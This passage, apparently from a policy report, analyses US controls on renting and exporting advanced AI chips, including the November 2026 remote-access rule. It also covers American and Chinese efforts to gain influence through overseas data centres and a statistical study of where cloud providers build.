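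No president has used the act this way for cloud computing, but a dispute over masks suggests what might happen. In April 2020, after President Trump invoked the act against the manufacturer 3M, the company said the administration had asked it to stop exporting respirators from the United States to Canada and Latin America, and to import more from its overseas factories. 3M objected that stopping the exports would have humanitarian consequences and might provoke retaliation. Within days, the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from China, and continue its exports. The administration could press an American company to redirect foreign production, but 3M had needed China's approval to ship the first 10 million masks. Computing capacity is easier to redirect, because a provider can assign a processor in Singapore to a customer in Texas without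 shipping anything.

American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. This staged return came closer to a priority rule for AI, although the reason was security rather than scarcity.

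## Deciding who may rent advanced chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For the next four years, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could usually rent them in another country, because American export law covered shipping a chip but not using one over a network. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, closed much of this gap in November 2026. Its new rule depends on where a data centre's customers are headquartered, and in five countries it gives American operators easier terms than it gives their competitors.

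### Buying and renting

BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 falls in the strictest category, and Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is slightly above that. To measure the capacity of a whole data centre, officials add up the TPPs of its chips.

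The 2022 controls depended on where a chip was going. A supplier needed a licence to send an H100 to Shanghai but not to Singapore, and nobody needed one to rent out an H100 already in Singapore. BIS's long-standing view that remote use is not an export covered rented computing power too, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That view made sense while the main worry was that a foreign army might take the hardware apart or build it into a weapon, since a customer who rents a computer never receives it. But an AI lab can get the model it wants without receiving the chips, by uploading its data, training the model and downloading the weights.

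The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March carrying 60 hard drives with 4.8 petabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train their models before taking the results home. Such rentals were generally legal unless the provider knew that the customer was working on weapons or military intelligence.

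### The headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first dealt with the narrower problem of Chinese companies buying chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a test based on the buyer's nationality, in force since 17 November 2023. A supplier must find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. If either headquarters is in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the sale needs a licence wherever the chips are going. Group D:5 is the list of countries under an American arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. A test based on where companies are registered would have been easy to evade, since Tencent, for example, would have counted as a Cayman Islands company.

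The test applied only to buyers. ByteDance could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company that had needed no licence to buy them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, typically ones owned by non-Chinese companies.

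### The caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a much more ambitious system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country. BIS justified this partly by citing reports that Chinese companies were still using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls.

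The rule then made exceptions based on both location and nationality. It treated 18 allies as low-risk, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It kept the existing near-ban for Macau and the D:5 countries. All other countries fell in between, including Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 EU members.

For large cloud providers, the most valuable exception was the status of "universal validated end user". A company with its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for it once and then build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. In return, it had to keep the distribution of its AI computing power, including that of its parent and subsidiaries, within these limits:

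| Approved company's headquarters | Share outside the United States | Share outside the United States and the 18 allies | Share in any one country outside that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | at most 50% | at most 25% | at most 7% |
| One of the 18 allies | no limit | at most 25% | at most 7% |

Suppose an approved American provider owned a million H100s. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the in-between countries, but no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one of them, so it would need at least four such countries to use the full allowance. The other 250,000 could go to allies. If the provider wanted 100,000 chips in Malaysia, it would first have to expand its worldwide total to about 1.43 million (100,000 ÷ 0.07). For each extra chip in Malaysia, it would need roughly 13 more elsewhere.

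Companies from the in-between countries could apply for a national status with a fixed limit instead of a percentage. Each could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each company about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Buyers with neither status shared a national quota of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, which BIS could double if the country's government gave security assurances. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

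In some respects, these limits restricted American companies more than foreign ones. By 2027 an approved Malaysian company could have owned 320,000 H100s at home, while the American provider in the example could have put only 70,000 in Malaysia under its universal status. The 50% limit also restricted American providers more than German or Japanese ones. The main purpose of the limits was to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries.

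Under the rule, a buyer in an allied country could get chips without a licence only if it promised not to let any company located or headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies rent enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. Foreign customers could still use finished models through apps and other online services.

None of these limits took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

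### A year of doubt about the older test

The Diffusion Rule had moved the older headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS abandoned the rule and stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters asked whether the headquarters test still applied, a question that probably nobody had intended to raise.

About a year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that suppliers still needed a licence to sell to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer was. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) listed the two most strictly controlled categories of chips as subject to this test. The guidance also allowed data centre operators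 acting in good faith to keep using and servicing their existing machines until further notice.

This settled who could buy chips but did not change who could rent them. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved applications to export some chips there from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

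### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on renting chips, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for all AI. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

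The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but the legal problem it addresses is much older.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, extends the headquarters test from the buyer of the chips to the buyer's customers. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Export law counts awareness that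 something is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking. The bureau will review applications case by case.

The new restriction depends on who the customer is, so the data centre can be in any country. Its main targets are in countries such as Malaysia that are under no embargo. The summary published with *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) refers instead to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations". That would be a much smaller change, since sales to those places already needed a licence.

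"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That limit equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 each. BIS's explanation refers to access for "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, so an operator with several small Chinese customers would be wise to count their access together.

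The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of work but slower links between chips. With 758 H800s, the same training would take about 3,700 hours (2,788,000 ÷ 758), or five months. The threshold therefore allows enough chips to train a model that was impressive two years ago, but today's leading labs train on far larger clusters.

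TPP measures capacity, not use over time, so a lab that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it. The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system, so a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators. This would work well for running a finished model for users, because each site can run its own copy, but much worse for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results.

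The rule also applies when an operator changes who uses its chips after buying them. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 chips for local banks and later rents 500 of its B200s to a lab in Beijing. The chips don't move, but American export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, and the company needs a licence for it. The chips give BIS one basis for jurisdiction over the Malaysian company because they depend on American technology, even if a Taiwanese factory made them. BIS decides when to use that authority based on the customer's nationality.

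Data centres that already supplied significant computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS is more confident of its power over future exports than over chips already exported. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

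One large exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for an online shop or videos for a social network. ByteDance could presumably keep using rented chips to choose TikTok videos. But the same chips can train a language model, so the operator has to find out which one its customer is doing.

### Two orders for one site

The second main part of the rule depends on the nationality of the data centre's operator. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. This part requires no licence if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever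 exports or transfers the chips must file reports, which Stan says are monthly.

Consider two orders for a data centre campus in Johor, Malaysia. A subsidiary of an American provider orders 2,000 B200s for one hall, and a Malaysian-owned company orders 2,000 from the same supplier for the next. Each order has a total of about 72 million TPP, so each operator reaches the 12 million limit when it rents a sixth of its chips to Chinese customers. If the two halls are separate data centres with no shared systems, the rule treats the orders as follows:

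| Chips rented to Chinese-headquartered customers | American-parented operator | Malaysian operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | No licence, monthly reports | Licence because the chips are going to Malaysia |
| 300 (10.8 million TPP) | No licence, monthly reports | Licence because the chips are going to Malaysia |
| 400 (14.4 million TPP) | Licence because of the customers | Licence because of both the destination and the customers |

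The hardware, host state and electricity supply are the same. In the first two cases the American operator can install its chips as soon as they arrive, while the Malaysian one must wait for a decision in Washington that may go against it. Even a three-month wait for approval would put it at a disadvantage, because faster chips come out so often. If the American company bought the Malaysian one, its next order would no longer need a licence for the destination.

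BIS can defend the distinction because it can question an American parent's managers, inspect its records and have it prosecuted in the United States, which gives it more reason to believe what the company reports. But American ownership has not always kept Chinese customers away. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes had used Amazon's cloud, through intermediaries, to access restricted chips. This was probably legal at the time, and it shows why the rule's customer provisions apply to American operators too.

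The exclusion also applies to companies from America's allies. A French or Japanese company building in Singapore needs the same licence as a Singaporean one, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let the French or Japanese company apply for universal status on nearly the same terms as Amazon. In this respect the new rule relies more on provider nationality than the one it replaces. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was reviewing the measure.

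### Providers as gatekeepers

A rule about renting only works if someone checks the tenants. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues had already proposed a broader version of this job in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that governments should use large compute providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, somewhat as they use banks against money laundering, because a few providers stand between the chips and many AI developers. They gave providers four roles:

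| Role | Task | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and infrastructure from theft and sabotage | Guarded buildings, strict access controls, encrypted memory for model weights |
| Record-keeper | Keep information that regulators may need | Verified customer identities and logs of the chips each customer used, and for how long |
| Verifier | Check what customers say about their work | Usage data and, for detailed claims, tools that are still experimental |
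| Enforcer | Refuse, limit or end service when a customer breaks the rules | Software that can cap or suspend an account, and a way to warn other providers |

Keeping records is the easiest role, because providers already log chip-hours in order to send bills. From these logs, a provider can calculate the most computing a customer could have done:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak speed × time

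An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A customer that rents 5,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, can perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The Biden administration required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the provider could rule out that the customer had trained such a model without looking at the customer's data. The provider could not rule this out if the customer had also rented chips elsewhere, which is why Heim and colleagues wanted providers to share some information.

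It is harder to verify what the computing was for. Heim and colleagues thought providers could often tell training from everyday use by patterns visible from outside. In training, thousands of chips usually run near full power for weeks and exchange large amounts of data with each other. A finished model that serves the public exchanges more data with the outside world, and its load rises and falls with the time of day. These patterns would probably help an operator enforce the exception for recommender systems, but only partly, because companies train those systems too. To prove what data a customer used or what a model can do, a provider would have to look inside the customer's work or use methods that are not yet ready for ordinary use.

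Enforcement is technically simple, because a provider can suspend an account through its control plane in minutes. Judging the customer correctly is harder. A mistaken suspension could stop a hospital's systems, and a customer that one provider rejects can try another.

The proposal works best for a home state whose companies hold most of the market. Washington can give Amazon, Microsoft and Google all four roles by ordinary legislation. It can give them to a Malaysian operator only by attaching conditions to the chips, as the November rule does, or by persuading the Malaysian government to pass a similar law.

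### Laws and proposals

American officials have tried to make identity checks compulsory before. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under an executive order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. The rule would have required American companies that rent out computing power to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. A later order by President Biden added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

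The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back. The November rule requires some of the same work but is narrower. Operators must find out which customers are Chinese, but there is no general system for identifying foreign customers.

Congress has been slower to act on remote access itself. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, its second attempt after a September 2024 version that never became law. The act would give the policy a firmer legal basis because it covers use over a network directly, while the November rule has to rely on controlling the sale or transfer of a chip. It would also settle some of the doubt about remote use raised by the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

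The act could matter most for data centres inside the United States. The November rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover chips that an American provider installs in Virginia. As written, the rule doesn't stop a company in Beijing from renting a thousand H100s there, although the same rental in Johor would require a licence. BIS may have accepted this because an American site is easier to monitor. But most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so this is a large omission in a rule meant to limit Chinese companies' access.

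John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Some lawmakers want to go further. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

### Early effects on Chinese labs

The best early evidence concerns Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the company expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres. This suggests that one of China's strongest labs does much of its work on rented foreign chips. However, the forecast assumes a complete loss of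 access, while the rule allows for licences, small rentals and, apparently, rentals in the United States.

It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Existing data centres can continue until February, and a model released this winter will have been mostly trained before the rule existed. Labs that train on their own chips also lose much less than labs that rent. The Financial Times described DeepSeek as an exception among Chinese developers because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls tightened and trained its models in China.

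### Whether BIS can enforce it

Shell companies are the most obvious way around a headquarters test. When the Malaysian data centre in the Wall Street Journal's story became nervous about American scrutiny, it asked its Chinese customer to stop renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The customer then registered a company in Malaysia with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. An operator that checked only the registration papers would not have found the Chinese connection.

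The duty to investigate indirect ownership and control is a sensible response, and the operator often has better evidence than the company register provides. The operator can see who pays the bills, where the engineers log in from and what language they use with the support desk. But it has a reason not to look closely if doing so would lose it a large customer, and nominee shareholders can make even honest checks fail.

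The United States has also put off a related rule against evasion, which extends its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year in November, after a trade truce with Beijing. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The headquarters test for chips still applies, but the delay shows that the United States will bargain with China over how strictly it restricts the affiliates of blacklisted companies.

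Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. The scale of chip smuggling into China gives reason for doubt, because rentals are harder to check than servers, which inspectors can count. An inspector who visits a data centre in Johor can confirm that all the chips are there and still not know who is using them. To find out, BIS depends on the operator's records.

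BIS does have a strong threat, because an operator that loses access to American chips has little future in AI. Even a modest chance of getting caught may deter a large company with a reputation to protect and plans to expand. It will do much less to deter a small firm that exists mainly to serve one Chinese customer. Under the rule, host countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system. This gives Malaysia and Singapore a reason to do some of the checking themselves.

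### A push towards Chinese chips

The last objection is that the rule could help the Chinese chip industry it is meant to hold back. If Chinese labs can't rent Nvidia chips abroad, they have more reason to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which then use the revenue to develop better chips. Operators in the five countries might also buy Chinese chips if American licences are slow. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported on 17 November that China's commerce ministry had threatened to respond if the United States acted unilaterally.

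The strength of this objection depends on how many chips Chinese companies can make. American chipmakers still dominate the world market, and Chinese producers have trouble meeting demand at home. For the next year or two, a lab that loses its rented Nvidia chips probably won't be able to replace all of that computing power. The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made or packaged abroad, which should slow the replacement of Nvidia's chips. The objection is more persuasive over a longer period, because customers that have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not come back.

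A Malaysian operator is less free to switch to Chinese chips than this argument implies. In May 2025, when it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, on the grounds that Huawei had probably made them with American technology. An operator that gives up waiting for a licence to buy from Nvidia could therefore need American permission to use Huawei's chips too.

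## Building data centres abroad to gain influence

A government that can deny a country advanced chips can also offer them on conditions. The United States has done this openly since 2025, offering export licences, loans and diplomatic help in return for investment, security guarantees and distance from Chinese suppliers. China has offered credit and affordable equipment for longer, but it has fewer advanced chips to sell.

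### What a home state gains from an offer

A country that wants a large AI data centre needs money, chips and someone to run it, and a foreign government can help with each. Suppose a foreign state bank lends a company in the host country $1 billion for ten years at 5% interest, when a commercial bank would charge 8%. With equal annual payments, the company pays about $130 million a year instead of $149 million, saving about $195 million over ten years. If the loan can only be spent on equipment from the lender's country, a supplier from that country can win the contract even if its prices are higher than its competitors'.

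The lending state may only want the sale, or it may also want a concession from the host when the deal is signed, such as a promise to stop buying from a rival. If local ministries and banks later move their systems into the new data centre, the operator's home state has more data it can demand and more customers it can cut off. But the host bargains hardest before the chips arrive, so its concessions at that stage are weak evidence of how it will behave once it depends on the chips.

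A government gives up almost nothing when it grants an export licence. Washington can offer chip licences as a favour only because it requires them. The favour is worth less to a buyer who can get similar chips elsewhere, but at present few buyers can.

### The American AI exports programme

President Trump created the programme by executive order on 23 July 2025. According to the Commerce Department's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the programme aims to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI by spreading American technology. The department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's term "super intelligence".

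Groups of companies, called consortia, apply with a package for foreign buyers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each package has to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. A buyer can take only some of them. The conditions depend heavily on nationality:

| Part of the package | Condition |
|---|---|
| Lead company | Organised under US law, with its main place of business in the United States |
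| Hardware | At least 51% of the value from manufacturing based in the United States |
| AI model | At least 51% American ownership and control of the company that owns it |
| Open-weight model | An American-controlled company can qualify by deploying and supporting the model |
| Foreign "national champion" | Can supply the main hardware or model in exceptional cases, but only for its own country |

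Under the last condition, a French AI company could lead the model layer of a package for France but not for Brazil. The hardware condition may be hard to meet, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, an application to Commerce is also stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern" such as China.

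The programme doesn't guarantee its benefits. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that runs it, says that a package "may receive" one or more of the following: advocacy with foreign governments, promotion at official events, priority consideration on export controls and help in getting federal finance. A package that gets priority consideration or a referral to a lender could still be refused a licence or a loan. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, backed the programme from the start (EXIM, 2025). Pillsbury reports that the bank opened a dedicated scheme, ExportAI, on 21 May 2026. Federal agencies could provide loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk.

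Companies submitted three times as many applications as officials had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The report adds that officials worried about staff shortages at Commerce and the State Department. Commerce had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within 60 more days, according to its call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026). An application that arrived complete on the last day, 30 June, should therefore have had an answer by about 19 September. Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November.

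American diplomats will now offer these from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support on a single deal without offering all five layers. This should suit buyers better, since few governments want to replace everything at once.

It is too early to judge the programme by its sales, but a weakness in its design is that it can support deals that companies would pursue anyway. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft and not to approve such deals. If Microsoft was going to build in a country regardless, official backing wins the United States no additional influence there. The Commerce Department asks applicants how American support would affect the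 buyer's choice, but applicants have an incentive to say that it would be decisive.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, with countries the US trusts. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch in December 2025 (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 by August 2026. In June, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) listed the UAE and Qatar among the members.

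Members get better access to one another's markets and, they hope, to American technology. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The United States gets partners for moving production out of China and a forum for promoting its view of AI policy. In June it published a separate statement, which 35 countries had signed by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI.

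The commitments are still fairly loose. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten countries, including the United States and India, signed a further declaration in San Francisco in November, agreeing to treat protecting supply chains as a shared task. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the United States will finance and oversee its plans, which include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. A single large data centre can cost several billion dollars, far more than the entire fund.

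### Who controls what in Abu Dhabi

In the Gulf the bargains are more specific. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus with a planned power supply of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first project there is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster whose partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. They and the two governments divided the roles as follows:

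| Role or commitment | Who or what |
|---|---|
| Owner and builder | G42, an Emirati AI company, through its data-centre subsidiary Khazna |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Main chip supplier | Nvidia |
| Permitted users of the campus | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, under access rules that both governments oversee |
| Emirati commitments | Investment in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, closer alignment with American security rules, and safeguards against diversion of chips |

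G42, the owner, is close to the host government because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. But the US government can give orders to OpenAI and Oracle because they are American companies, and it can attach conditions to the chips no matter who runs them. The UAE gets a large industry and some capacity of its own, while American companies run most of the machines there.

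G42 had made its concession on Chinese equipment earlier. It had used Huawei hardware and held shares in Chinese companies, but in December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out the hardware because it could not work with both sides. The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to strip Chinese equipment from its operations as part of a security arrangement in which the Biden administration was closely involved. The American government thus helped to set the terms of Microsoft's investment.

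The US licensed chip exports to the UAE more slowly than the announcements suggested. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of its annual share under the plan. The delay allowed Washington to keep bargaining over security and investment after the announcements.

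### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership in November 2025, and the US Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy as many chips as G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Saudi Arabia had already let in Chinese cloud providers. Alibaba Cloud formed a joint venture with Saudi Telecom in 2022, and Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. Neither government announced that the partnership would close these operations. Saudi Arabia therefore seems to have conceded less than G42 did, at least in public, although Humain's machines may be subject to stricter terms than others in the country.

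The newest agreement is with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out licences for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar operated by American companies. The deal includes rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance.

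If Qatar uses its full allowance, American companies will run two-thirds of these chips. The companies also take on the risks of operating in a region where attacks have already damaged data centres.

### Chinese credit and Chinese clouds

China started earlier, with the Digital Silk Road, the part of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme that covers telecoms, data centres and other digital systems. According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, its tools have included cheap export credit for Chinese companies and political favours for host governments. The aim is partly commercial, but Beijing has also explicitly encouraged its technology companies to expand abroad to extend Chinese influence.

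In June 2021 Senegal's president, Macky Sall, opened a national data centre near Dakar, which the government had built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. He told ministries to move their data there from servers abroad, and presented the move as a gain in sovereignty. The Senegalese state operates the site, so China's influence comes from the debt and from Senegal's need for Huawei's parts and repairs. That influence is weaker than the control an operator has through a control plane.

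Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also run clouds abroad, mostly for commercial reasons. Alibaba Cloud followed its customers abroad. By 2017, more than 100 Chinese software companies were using it for their exports. In September 2025 it announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. The Chinese state has sometimes helped more directly. According to research cited by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, it sponsored an Alibaba data centre in Manila while Chinese and Philippine ships were clashing in disputed waters.

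Washington has tried to keep other countries off Chinese clouds. In 2020 the State Department launched the Clean Network, a campaign against Chinese telecoms and internet companies. Its "Clean Cloud" part labelled Alibaba's and Tencent's services unsafe, and the first Trump administration claimed to have signed up more than 30 countries and territories. Under American pressure, TikTok announced in 2021 that it was moving its non-Chinese business from Alibaba's cloud to Amazon's. Unlike the Clean Network, the current American programmes offer an alternative to countries that turn down the Chinese offer.

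Because Chinese chips are in short supply, Beijing has few AI accelerators to promise other countries. It can still offer ordinary cloud services, cheap construction and open-weight models, which may be enough for a government that mainly wants to digitise its tax records.

### What predicts whose cloud a country hosts

If these offers and pressures worked well, their effects should be visible in where American and Chinese providers have built data centres. Lehdonvirta and colleagues were the first to test this statistically. They used October 2023 data on the same six American and Chinese providers as in their first map of AI compute, but counted availability zones, each roughly one to three large data centres. Of 526 zones worldwide, 73 were in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries and territories, including Hong Kong. American providers ran 219 of the 316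 and Chinese providers 97.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues set out three explanations for where cloud providers build data centres abroad. The economic explanation is that providers build where their home country already exports a lot. The great-power explanation is that the US and Chinese governments persuade or coerce other countries to use their own companies' clouds. The third is that host governments choose the cloud that suits their own security, using investment rules, subsidies and public contracts.

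To compare them, the researchers estimated a logistic regression, a method for relating a share or probability to several factors at once. With p as the share of a country's zones that American companies run, the model is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁(imports) + β₂(exports) + β₃(cooperation) + β₄(conflict)

The import and export factors compare a country's trade with the United States to its trade with China, so a higher value means a tilt towards America. Cooperation is 1 for members of NATO and other formal American allies, −1 for members and observers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (and Hong Kong), and 0 for the rest. Conflict covers militarised disputes from 1990 to 2014, when the data end. It is 1 for a country that was on the opposite side from the United States, −1 for one that was opposite China, and 0 for neither. All four factors are then rescaled so that one unit is one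 standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ.

The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors (a measure of their uncertainty) in brackets. If the model's assumptions hold, a coefficient at least about twice the size of its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Factor | Trade only | Security only | Both | Both, plus a separate effect for each country |
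|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 0.44 (0.15) | – | 0.38 (0.16) | 0.53 (0.40) |
| Exports | −0.16 (0.15) | – | 0.15 (0.19) | −0.01 (0.39) |
| Cooperation | – | 0.40 (0.11) | 0.30 (0.12) | 0.51 (0.32) |
| Conflict | – | −0.26 (0.13) | −0.40 (0.14) | −0.54 (0.36) |
| Share of variation explained (pseudo-R²) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues base their conclusions on the model with both kinds of factor. In that model, a shift of one standard deviation in imports towards the United States multiplies the odds that a zone is American by 1.46. The same shift in cooperation multiplies them by 1.35, and in conflict by 0.67. For a country that is average in every other respect, the model predicts that about 83% of zones will be American if the country has had a dispute with China, 69% if it has had one with neither power, and 49% if it has had one with the United States.

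### Why host states get the credit

The import result favours the economic explanation. A foreign cloud could instead be bringing in more foreign goods, but a cloud that promoted trade should also affect exports, and the study found no link with exports.

The cooperation result fits both of the other explanations. Finland, Norway and Sweden hosted only American clouds, perhaps because Washington pressured them or because they trusted an ally. To distinguish between the explanations, Lehdonvirta and colleagues look at conflict. They find that countries in conflict with a great power host fewer of its clouds, whereas they should host more if great powers used data centres alongside military pressure, as China may have done in Manila. Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States and has no formal American alliance, yet all its cloud zones were American. The researchers conclude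 that governments avoid clouds that a hostile state could use against them.

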